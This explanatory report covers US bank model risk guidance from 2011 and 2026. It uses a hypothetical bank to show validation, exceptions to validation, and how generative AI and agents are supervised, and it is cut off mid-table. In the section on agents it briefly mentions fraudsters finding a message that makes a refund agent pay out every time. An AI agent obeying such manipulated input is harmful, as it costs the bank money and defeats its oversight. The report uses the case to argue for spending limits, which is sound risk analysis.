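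Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that most companies have bought AI tools for their staff without working out what to do next. One executive had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the spending had achieved. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Flat margins make it unlikely that AI has already taken over much important work, but firms may still have deployed it widely. Starbucks, for example, put its app in stores across North America and then scrapped it.

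This can be reconciled with the surveys. In Deloitte's survey, 93% of finance chiefs said their organisation used AI extensively or modestly across several key functions. Within the finance department, the most common use was for tasks such as organising meeting transcripts and drafting emails, at 51%. Executives can truthfully report widespread, untracked AI use at firms where mistakes usually have minor consequences, such as a badly worded email.

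The dangerous uses seem to be at a minority of firms, many of them large. McKinsey, another consulting firm, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026). At smaller companies the figure was 22%. A gap between deployment and oversight could open quickly at large companies, which are also the ones analysts follow most closely.

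Firms also stop projects themselves. Peck reports that banks are holding back from big changes because they fear hacks, or having to pay when an agent buys something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told her that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". In 2025 the average company abandoned 46% of its AI trials, according to an S&P Global survey reported by Fortune (2025). Systems that never go live need no monitoring, though many of these trials probably ended because they cost too much or weren't useful enough, not because a risk team stopped them.

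Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI and heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors, argues in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026) that slow companies will lose to competitors who won't wait. He may be right about the competitors, but he also cites Ford as a company that went too fast and points out that only 22% of S&P 500 companies disclose that their board oversees AI. Some boards may oversee AI without disclosing it. A company can be slow to adopt AI and still have too little oversight of what it has adopted. For example, a retailer with four refund agents and no testers has a worse oversight gap than one with 480 systems and a review team that sorts them properly.

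A more serious challenge to the worry is that good oversight may speed deployment. PwC suggests that companies without a formal approach to AI risk may be confining themselves to small, isolated projects. If so, the 49% that lack one often have the least to oversee. In Grant Thornton's survey, 74% of the firms that had fully integrated AI were strongly confident of passing an audit, far more than among firms in general. IBM found that companies that build controls into their AI systems deploy 16 times as many agents. If better oversight causes wider deployment, a chief executive under pressure from investors has good reason to hire testers first.

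The link could also run the other way or have another cause. A rich, well-run company can afford both agents and testers. Companies that have deployed a lot may also be overconfident because nothing has gone wrong yet. Companies that sell controls benefit from the finding that controls pay for themselves. An official survey that followed the same firms for several years could test the link by checking whether firms that add reviewers go on to deploy more than similar firms that don't.

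Even if controls prove worthwhile, they take time to build, and impatience may lead firms to deploy AI before they are ready. Greg Ulrich of Mastercard said that when a company speeds up one step in an 80-step process, the next step develops a backlog. Tools that make agents quicker to build will likewise create a backlog for the people who review them. At the same event, Matthieu Caillat of AXA said his company used to "measure twice and cut once" but no longer can, because its conclusions go out of date before it can be certain of them. This is sensible for choosing which AI projects to back, but for an agent that pays insurance claims, skipping the second measurement would mean skipping the review.

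## What must a bank do before it uses a model?

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC set out how a bank should test a model before relying on it and keep testing it afterwards. The OCC published this guidance as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter text that keeps the basic procedure but leaves more of the detail to each bank. Neither text is a law. The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, for which the OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework.

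Calder, a hypothetical bank with $60 billion in assets, plans to make 60,000 personal loans a year averaging $15,000 each, a total of $900 million. Its new credit-scoring model uses applicants' income, debts and repayment history to estimate the chance that they will default, meaning fall 90 days behind on payments within a year. Calder wants to approve anyone whose estimated chance of default is below 8%.

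### Deciding what counts as a model

Under the 2011 guidance, a model was a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Calder's credit model clearly qualifies, but a line of software that rejects applicants under 18 doesn't, because it estimates nothing. The spreadsheet staff use to divide an applicant's total monthly debts by income is harder to classify, because it only does arithmetic but informs a lending decision. A cautious bank might have put it through the whole procedure.

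Since 17 April 2026, the federal banking agencies have defined a model as a "complex" quantitative method. The new definition no longer lists "mathematical" among the theories a model can apply, and it excludes simple arithmetic, such as in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), thinks the agencies wanted fewer systems to fall under the guidance.

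This saves work on trivial tools, but a simple tool can do real damage. In 2011 the regulators warned that spreadsheets built by the people who use them are particularly prone to model risk. If Calder's spreadsheet leaves out student loans, applicants with student loans look safer than they are. The credit model's validators should catch this when they check its inputs, but nobody has to check a spreadsheet that doesn't feed a model.

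### Listing, ranking and documenting

Calder next adds the credit model to its inventory. The 2011 guidance suggested recording each model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects it to remain valid. Calder's entry notes that the income figure comes from a supplier's program that reads applicants' bank statements, so anyone who changes that program can see that the change affects lending decisions.

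The bank then ranks the model by importance. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies bases a model's materiality on its exposure, meaning how much of the business depends on its output, and its purpose, meaning what the bank uses it for. The bank also considers how complex the model is and how good its data are. If Calder's model underestimates defaults by one percentage point, and the bank loses 60 cents of every dollar it has lent to a defaulter, the mistake costs $5.4 million a year, so the model ranks near the top. A model that forecasts Friday queues in branches ranks at the bottom, and since April 2026 the bank has needed to do little more than keep it on the list and watch whether anyone starts using it for something important.

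The bank next documents the model. The 2011 standard was that someone unfamiliar with the model should be able to understand from the documentation how it works and what its limits are. The regulators noticed that developers who know a model well may see little point in writing this down, and told banks to give them an incentive. Calder's developers write that they built the model from 200,000 loans made between 2021 and 2023, and that the data contain nothing about applicants the bank turned down.

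### The three parts of validation

Validation begins with conceptual soundness, or whether the design, data and assumptions suit the intended use. Calder's validators notice that self-employed people received only 5% of the loans in the data, but the bank plans to advertise to them and expects them to make up 15% of new borrowers. The model also relies on an applicant's average income over the past three months. This is a fair guide to a nurse's income, but it overstates the annual income of a roofer who applies in September, after the best three months of the year.

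The validators test how much this matters by changing the input and watching the output, which is called sensitivity analysis. When they use twelve months of income instead of three, the predicted default rate barely changes for employees but rises from 3% to nearly 5% for the self-employed.

The next part is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. Calder's validators take 20,000 loans from 2024, run each application through the model as if it had just arrived, and count the borrowers who defaulted within a year.

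| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults the model predicted | Range to expect from chance | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19,000 | 490 | 447 to 533 | 494 |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 30 | 19 to 41 | 54 |
| All | 20,000 | 520 | 475 to 565 | 548 |

The model passes overall and for employees but fails for the self-employed, whose defaults were almost twice what it predicted. The failure hardly affects the total because only one loan in twenty went to a self-employed borrower.

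The 2011 guidance advised using several tests because some are better for checking forecasts and others for checking whether a model ranks people correctly. Calder's model ranks people reasonably well. The half of self-employed borrowers it rated riskier accounted for 39 of the 54 defaults. But it underestimates the risk for both the safer and the riskier borrowers in this group.

Calder plans to lend the self-employed $135 million a year. Suppose it keeps 2.8% of that after paying for funds and staff, before defaults. At the predicted default rate of 3%, defaults cost 1.8% of the money lent and the bank makes $1.35 million. At a default rate of 5.4%, they cost 3.24% and the bank loses about $600,000.

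Validation continues after launch as ongoing monitoring, to catch changes in the customers, the market or the model's inputs. Before launch, the validators agree on what the bank will measure and what result will make it step in.

### Effective challenge, and a limit

Calder's head of lending wants to launch the model anyway because it passed overall and the failed test involved only 54 defaults. Regulators use "effective challenge" to mean critical review by people who can get a model changed. In 2011 they wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

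At Calder, the validators don't report to the head of lending and get no bonus for a launch. The 2011 guidance suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. Calder's validators know enough statistics to show that 54 defaults instead of 30 can't plausibly be bad luck, and enough about lending to ask when roofers get paid. They also need senior managers to back their power to block the launch, because without that power nobody acts on their reports.

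The regulators warned that a model's users are a weak substitute for such a team because people seldom question a result that suits them. For example, a head of lending may not question a low predicted default rate, because it lets them approve more loans.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the bank resolves them. Calder approves the model for use with employees. The model may rank self-employed applicants but not approve them. A loan officer makes that decision by looking at twelve months of income, and the bank caps these loans at $30 million a year until a corrected version of the model passes the test.

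The bank gives up $105 million of planned lending that would have lost money at the planned prices, but the head of lending still misses a target.

### Monitoring, and validating again

Defaults can take up to a year to appear, so waiting for them would mean making 60,000 loans before learning anything. The 2011 guidance therefore recommended early-warning measures. Calder counts the borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. It expects 0.8% to do so and has set an alarm at 1.1%.

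Seven months after launch, the figure reaches 1.2%. The model hasn't changed, but a price-comparison website has started sending Calder applicants that other lenders have refused. The bank suspends automatic approvals for applicants from the website while the validators investigate.

Calder also tracks overrides, the cases in which loan officers overrule the model. In the first year they approve 400 people whom the model would have rejected. The model's predictions imply 40 defaults in this group, an average rate of 10%, but only 13 people default. The 2011 guidance treated overrides that consistently outperform a model as a common sign that it needs revising. However, the officers presumably picked the most promising of the rejected applicants, so the model's predictions may still be accurate for the rest.

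Meanwhile, the developers have rebuilt the model to use twelve months of income. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should validate a material change before putting it into use and test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. The validators need new loans for this test because they found the flaw using the 2024 ones. Among 600 self-employed borrowers from early 2025, the old version predicts 18 defaults and the new one predicts 31, while 34 borrowers actually defaulted. After checking that the new version performs no worse for employees, Calder lifts the cap and updates the inventory.

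The 2026 guidance doesn't contain that instruction about material changes. The agencies mention the frequency and scope of changes only as a factor in when and how a bank validates. A bank whose supplier updates its program every quarter therefore has more room to decide that an update doesn't need a new test.

### What else changed in April 2026

| | 2011 guidance, until 17 April 2026 | 2026 guidance |
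|---|---|---|
| Banks addressed | All banks supervised by the Federal Reserve and the OCC, scaled to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Reviewers need enough independence to stay objective |
| Frequency | A review of every model at least once a year | No set interval |
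| Suppliers' models | Obtain evidence and test results from the supplier, validate the bank's own use, and plan for losing the supplier | Understand the model, monitor its results, and document any customisation |

The size limit is new for most banks. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied the old text to every banking organisation it supervised. The FDIC adopted that text in its own *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), but didn't expect it to matter to banks with under $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or risky. Sullivan & Cromwell think the $30 billion figure comes from the OCC's cutoff for community banks.

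A $25 billion bank with Calder's credit model isn't necessarily exempt from the federal guidance on model risk. In *Agencies Revise Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC explains that the guidance generally doesn't apply to banks of that size unless they have significant exposure to model risk. The bank will usually be the first to judge whether its exposure is significant.

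The new guidance changes the detail on independence more than the principle. The 2011 guidance already treated independence as a means to an end, to be judged by actions and outcomes. The law firm Orrick points out in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the new text lacks the old one's detailed treatment of reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. That's reasonable if the review is rigorous, but a head of validation now has less guidance to cite if the chief executive wants to move the team into the lending department.

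The annual review could end with the validators simply confirming their earlier work. The OCC's notice of the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), cites a 2025 bulletin in which the OCC told community banks they didn't have to validate models every year. The notice also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

Under the 2011 guidance, Calder would have needed a plan in case its supplier's income program became unavailable. The 2026 guidance doesn't mention such plans, but Sullivan & Cromwell advises banks that depend heavily on suppliers to think carefully before dropping such plans.

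### Using a model before validation is complete

The 2011 guidance, too, let banks use a model before fully validating it, in two situations. If a bank couldn't do the necessary validation beforehand "because of data paucity or other limitations", it had to record this, tell users and senior management, and add other controls to compensate for the uncertainty. The staff who controlled model risk could also grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedure, but the regulators wanted checks on that power, such as a timeline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use.

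In the 2026 guidance, the agencies write that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but that some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need", may require a bank to use the model sooner. In that case, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

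The old exceptions clause didn't list acceptable reasons, so a bank could probably have used it for an urgent launch. The new text makes this easier by naming a business reason, whereas the main example in 2011 was a lack of data. It also leaves out two safeguards, a deadline for finishing the validation and a rule on who may grant the exception.

In *From compliance to value*, the consulting firm KPMG tells banks that regulators have now approved "provisional use", which lets the model risk team stop being a gatekeeper and helps the bank get to market faster. KPMG sells help with this change. It does tell banks to build formal controls for provisional use, but the term and the emphasis on speed are KPMG's own.

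### Could investors create an urgent business need?

The agencies don't define the term. The clearest cases are those where waiting is dangerous. A bank's fraud model may stop working when criminals change their methods, or a recession may make its credit model useless. Using an unvalidated replacement for a few weeks could then be safer than keeping a model the bank knows is wrong.

Suppose, by contrast, that Calder's chief executive has told analysts the new loans will launch by the end of March, but validation will take until the middle of May. The head of lending asks for an exception. Citing the share price would look bad, so he or she cites a competitor that already approves loans in minutes. That competitor may be real, but the request would look much the same whether Calder feared losing customers or disappointing investors on results day.

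The agencies wrote that circumstances may "necessitate" early use of a model. On a plain reading, investors' impatience alone shouldn't qualify, because a promise to analysts doesn't make early use necessary. But in their introduction the agencies describe the continued use of models as essential to banks' competitiveness, and the head of lending can quote that in support of early use. In practice, the bank can probably present investors' impatience as competitive pressure, because it decides what is urgent before any examiner looks at the file.

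An exception may still be sensible if it has a tight limit. If Calder caps lending at $20 million until May and three times as many borrowers default as the model predicts, the extra defaults cost about $620,000. The same error on a full year's lending of $900 million would cost $28 million. The danger is that the model makes money, the cap rises, and the validators move on to models that haven't launched yet without finishing their work on this one. The 2011 guidance addressed this with a timeline for completing validation, and a bank can still set one for itself.

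Who grants the exception matters as much as its terms. A manager who cares a good deal about today's share price will launch early if allowed to, as the invented retailer's manager did. Requiring validation first prevents that. Validators with the power to grant exceptions can refuse them, but if the head of lending has that power, the procedure won't restrain the bank when it is in a hurry to launch.

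### Proportion to risk

The OCC said the agencies revised the guidance because practices that suit one bank may not suit another with different risks. It said they were also responding to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. According to Orrick, industry feedback and recent OCC comments suggested that the old guidance had been applied more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, said uncertainty about how the old guidance applied to newer technology had hurt banks' ability to innovate, as reported in the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026).

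The case for proportionate requirements is strong, for the same reason that it helps to sort AI systems by risk. But critics can reply that the 2011 guidance already allowed them. The regulators told banks to match the rigour of validation to a model's complexity and importance, and wrote that a small bank with a few simple models might need to do much less. If examiners ignored this, the agencies could have corrected the examiners and kept the guidance.

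The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, called for repealing SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's label for the 2011 guidance. Some senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed because they wanted consistent supervision and audit, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*. Their jobs depend partly on such rules, but they also know best what happens when a validator has to refuse a launch. Risk.net's *Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'* quotes one of them as saying after the change that "everybody is in a state of mass confusion", but also reports that banks welcomed the chance to prioritise their reviews.

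RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) objects that regulators left out generative AI and agents just as banks were building AI into lending.

Whether proportionate review makes a bank safer depends on how the bank uses the time saved. Suppose Calder has 300 models and ten validators, and an annual review takes three days. Dropping the review for the 200 least important models frees 600 days of work a year, nearly three people's time. Calder could use that time for 15 more full validations of its most important models, at 40 days each. Or it could dismiss three validators and report lower costs. KPMG recommends the new guidance to banks both for moving experts to riskier models and for cutting the cost of control. The agencies didn't tell banks which to choose, and investors will see only the lower costs.

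## Do bank model rules cover generative AI and AI agents?

The US federal banking agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the model risk guidance they issued on 17 April 2026. A footnote describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving." A bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls on any excluded tool. So the procedure that the hypothetical bank Calder followed for its credit model doesn't extend to the chatbots and agents that investors ask about most.

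Calder still can't use generative AI and AI agents however it likes. Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote as leaving these tools under the general risk management that regulators expect of banks, and the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks must address these risks even without definitive guidance. But a general duty to be careful doesn't specify how many tests Calder should run or who can refuse a launch.

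The exclusion can also apply to only part of a process. Suppose a supplier provides the program that feeds income figures to Calder's credit model, then rebuilds that program around a language model. The program now falls outside the guidance, while the credit model is still covered. Calder's validators should still check the income figures, because they are an input to the credit model. But if Calder replaced the credit model with a language model that judged applicants directly, the guidance would no longer cover the lending decision, even though the decision would be harder to check. Fair-lending law would still apply to the decision.

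Before April 2026, it was unclear whether bank model rules covered generative AI and AI agents. The 2011 guidance predates generative AI, and its definition of a model, which required quantitative estimates, fits a credit score much better than an AI-written letter to a customer.

### Why the usual validation fits badly

Suppose Calder adds an assistant for its credit-card customers, built on a rented general-purpose model. At first the assistant only answers questions about fees. Later Calder turns it into an agent that settles disputes by refunding charges.

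Calder could check its credit model by counting defaults, but it has no similar test for its assistant's reply to a customer who asks why the bank charged her $35. Hundreds of different replies would be fine, and a bad one might be accurate in every sentence but fail to mention that she can get the fee back. Somebody has to judge each reply, and people judge differently. If two reviewers mark the same 500 replies, they might disagree about 40 of them when the assistant gets only about 15 wrong, which makes its error rate hard to measure. Calder can reduce the disagreement with a marking scheme, or by testing only plain facts such as the size of the fee. It can also have another AI do the marking, but then it has to validate that AI.

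The assistant's replies also vary from run to run, whereas Calder's credit model gives the same applicant the same score every time. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose it gets one particular question wrong 2% of the time. If 10,000 customers a year ask that question, about 200 of them get a wrong answer, but a single test has a 98% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, Calder has to ask the question about 150 times. Doing this for 400 test questions produces 60,000 replies. They cost little to produce, but a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Calder can set the model to choose the most likely word every time, but a customer who phrases the question differently may still get a different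 answer.

Because Calder rents the model, its validators can't compare the training data with the intended use, as they did for the credit model. A developer may not disclose what text it trained a language model on, and nobody designed the model to explain card fees. The agencies accept in the 2026 guidance that comparing some models' results with another model's is more practical than examining the theory. Calder could sensibly put its 400 questions to two developers' models and look into every difference, although both models may make the same mistake. The developer can also change the model on a date Calder didn't choose. If Calder asks the model the same set of questions every night, it will at least notice most large changes.

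Agents raise a further problem because they can act, while Calder's credit model only produces a number. An agent's risk depends mostly on what the bank permits it to do. Suppose the assistant settles 2,000 disputes a day and makes a wrong refund in 2% of them, averaging $30 each. It wastes about $1,200 a day, which Calder can estimate quite well by testing ordinary disputes. But if the agent may refund up to $500 a time with no daily limit, it could pay out $1 million on its worst day, perhaps after fraudsters have found a message that always works. Halving the error rate would save $600 a day but leave the worst case at $1 million. A limit of $10,000 a day would cut the worst case by 99%, even if the agent became no more accurate.

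Agents can also pass mistakes to each other. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, points out that the 2011 guidance dealt with individual models, each with an owner and a validator, while a bank may run several agents in one process, each working from the previous one's output. For example, a bank might handle disputes with five agents that in turn read the complaint, find the transaction, apply the bank's policy, pay, and write to the customer. If each is right 98% of the time, all five are right in only about 90% of disputes, assuming that their mistakes are independent and no agent catches another's. A validator who tested each agent separately would find error rates of only 2% and miss the combined rate of about 10%.

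The older principles are still useful. An independent reviewer with the power to block a launch is at least as useful for an agent as for a credit model, and Calder can write down what the agent is for, give it an owner and watch its results. But Calder has no equivalent for the agent of the back-test, a fairly easy calculation whose result the head of lending can't easily dispute. Without one, a validator who wants to delay the refund agent has to argue from judgment, which is harder to defend when the chief executive has already given analysts a launch date.

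### Was it right to leave them out?

The case for the exclusion is that poorly suited rules do harm. The American Banker piece argues that rigidly applying the 2011 guidance to language models created uncertainty about compliance and slowed thoughtful deployment. The technology also changes quickly, and a detailed rule from April might well have been out of date by autumn.

The same piece says the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit but took a risk by putting nothing in its place. It notes that they wrote the 2011 guidance after the financial crisis, in which banks had trusted models that badly underestimated losses and had too little independent challenge. It asks whether a bank could immediately name the one person accountable for each agent running in its critical processes. This seems the stronger argument, because the parts of the old procedure that fit badly are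 mostly statistical. The agencies could have asked banks only to list every system, name its owner and check it before launch, and that guidance would not have gone out of date by the autumn.

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that the federal agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, and that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

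The agencies presented the exclusion as one step in a longer process. The day the new guidance came out, the OCC (2026) said the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. As of early December 2026, more than seven months later, they do not seem to have issued it. A request for information only asks banks and the public for facts and opinions. Any guidance based on the answers would take longer still, and banks are launching agents in the meantime.

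In February 2026 the Treasury Department issued a glossary of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial firms, both voluntary and the first two of six planned resources, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026). Banks can use them as a starting point for structuring their own governance.

### What examiners were already asking

Bank examiners began asking about AI without waiting for written guidance. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, reports that these questions were coming up in routine examinations by June 2026. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking detailed questions about how banks govern AI, the risks from suppliers, and kill switches, which shut a system off at once.

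These questions suit agents better than the 2011 procedure does, because agents differ most from a credit model in their suppliers and in the ability to stop them. But a bank can answer a question about kill switches well and still be in trouble. Northmere, the invented insurer, could switch off its claims assistant in seconds but would lack the clerks to replace it. An examiner would also need to ask who does the work once the system is off, and a bank that has told investors about its savings on staff may be reluctant to answer.

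In October, Reuters reported that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Patrick Harker, who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have some of the tools they need even without federal rules on AI.

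State regulators acted before the OCC did. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). CSBS says it also has an AI advisory panel with members from universities, the financial industry and nonprofits.

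The 79% is a share of the number of banks, not of their assets, and the largest US banks mostly have national charters. Most state-supervised banks are far below the 2026 guidance's $30 billion threshold, so the playbook is most useful where that guidance is weakest. A small bank is also likely to buy its AI ready-made and to have nobody on staff who has validated a model, so an examiner's questions may be the first systematic check of its chatbot. But the playbook is optional (examiners "may" use it), so a state that is short of examiners can skip it.

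### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate how banks use AI in their normal business, from credit decisions and payments to customer service. In a footnote citing an executive order published in October 2026, the OCC explains that "Super Intelligence" covers the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the OCC's term also covers a program that transcribes meetings at Calder. The OCC used "AI" in April, so a bank has to read the two texts as using different words for the same thing.

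The OCC says that its April guidance still applies to conventional AI, and that the new framework is "more applicable" to generative AI and agents. The framework is the closest thing in federal bank supervision to a replacement for the coverage the footnote removed. It has sixteen components grouped into six pillars, with human control and cybersecurity each appearing under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
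|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank permits the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
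| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failure while its business continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; supplier risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The most useful suggestion in the OCC's November framework is that a bank may rank its uses of AI by their possible consequences, the authority given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC's example is a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance would not cover that agent, both because it is an agent and because it follows fixed rules, but the November framework would rank it near the top for risk.

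Calder's assistant would move up the ranking once it could issue refunds, even though the underlying model hadn't changed. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how many permissions the system has. The OCC also suggests a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change.

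The OCC distinguishes a person who approves each action before it happens, "in the loop", from a person who watches and can step in, "on the loop". If a Calder employee took two minutes to approve each of the 2,000 daily refunds, the bank would need about nine people, which would use up much of the saving from the agent, so Calder will be tempted to have one person watch a screen instead. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, someone on the loop should have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. When an agent pays within a second, a watcher can stop only later payments, so Calder would need to delay large refunds by an hour or so to give the watcher much chance of stopping them.

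Several components address the problems that make validation a poor fit. On model risk management, the OCC says some existing principles may be instructive, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks for a system that varies from run to run or that a supplier keeps updating. On monitoring, it suggests looking at rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance, which for Calder means the $1 million day as well as the $1,200 one. It also treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. The OCC directs examiners to the right places, but it doesn't specify how many times a bank should ask a question or how accurate a system must be.

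Almost all of the OCC's framework is optional. A bank "may" document what an agent is for, and the strength of its controls "could" increase with the harm a failure would do. The OCC writes that banks should identify, measure, monitor and control the risks that AI adds, but according to their own risk management frameworks. Some of its firmest wording limits examiners, who should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk their board is willing to accept) for AI. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC isn't asking banks to use the framework to assess themselves. The framework doesn't govern examiners from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

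A decent reason not to have a separate category for AI is that a wrong refund is an operational loss whether a clerk or an AI agent makes it. A separate AI department could also let the head of cards treat the agent as someone else's responsibility.

The framework isn't legally binding, but banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, for Reuters. The 2011 guidance was also formally optional, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, according to the American Banker piece. Calder's validators can now show the head of cards a list of things an examiner may ask about the refund agent, instead of only their own opinion. A repeat of 2011 is less likely because the OCC has disclaimed any new expectations much more explicitly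 this time. In August 2026 it and the FDIC also told examiners to focus on material financial risks, according to Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, which makes a repeat less likely too.

The OCC intends to update the framework regularly, so it may become firmer or looser. The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, which counts as a human in the loop under its own definitions.

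### Rules in other countries

Regulators elsewhere have mostly kept generative AI inside their rules. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, and Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has a guideline on the same subject, E-23. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has proposed guidelines specifically on AI risk, and the European Union has a law on the resilience of financial firms' technology, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

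| Rule | Status | Does it reach generative AI? | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, SS1/23 | In effect since 17 May 2024, for banks with permission to calculate their capital with their own models | Yes, because a model's output can be qualitative | Independent validation and approval |
| Canada, E-23 | Published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027, for federally regulated banks and insurers | Yes, because its definition of a model includes AI methods | Review and approval, scaled to the risk |
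| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | Proposed in November 2025, for all financial institutions | Yes, and it names both generative AI and AI agents | Testing, scaled to the risk |
| EU, DORA | Law, in application since 17 January 2025, for most kinds of financial firm | Only as software | Testing and approval of changes to systems |

The British and American rules differ mainly in how they define a model. The PRA's definition includes qualitative output as well as quantitative estimates, so its statement covers chatbots without mentioning them. If Calder were a British bank with permission to use its own capital models, it could not exclude the card assistant from its models just because the assistant writes sentences. Canada's guideline will also cover insurers, so if Northmere were Canadian, its claims assistant would need a review, in proportion to the risk, from May 2027.

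Including generative AI in the rules doesn't solve the technical problem. A British validator faces the same 60,000 replies as an American one, and may fill in a form designed for credit models and approve the assistant. But inclusion does mean that somebody independent has to review the system before it goes live and put their name to a decision, and the head of cards can't cite a footnote to avoid this. Singapore's approach is probably better, since its authority wrote the guidelines with agents in mind. As proposed, they would ask a firm to keep an inventory of its AI, rank each use by importance and test it accordingly. They are also guidelines, so a firm that departed from them would not be breaking the law, though the authority could take it into account when judging how risky the firm is.

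DORA is the only one of the four that is legislation. It requires firms to control changes to their computer systems, to test the systems that support important functions at least once a year, and to have a way out of contracts with the suppliers behind those functions. The American agencies dropped the last of these from their model guidance in April 2026. For a bank whose agents all depend on one developer's model, a tested way out could matter more than any validation report. But DORA covers whether systems are secure, keep running and recover when they fail, so an agent that stayed online but refunded the wrong customers could pass its tests.

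## What can supervisors do when a bank deploys without adequate controls?

Suppose Calder, the hypothetical bank with $60 billion in assets, lets its AI agent start issuing refunds before anyone independent has tested it. Calder has a national charter, so the OCC examines it. The examiners can make a remark that the bank is free to ignore, or take formal steps that could lead to a public order, a fine or a cap on the bank's size. Since 2 November 2026, a rule has narrowed the grounds on which the OCC and the FDIC can take those formal steps.

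### From a remark to a ceiling on growth

| Tool | Grounds for the OCC and the FDIC | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that doesn't justify a formal finding | Nothing |
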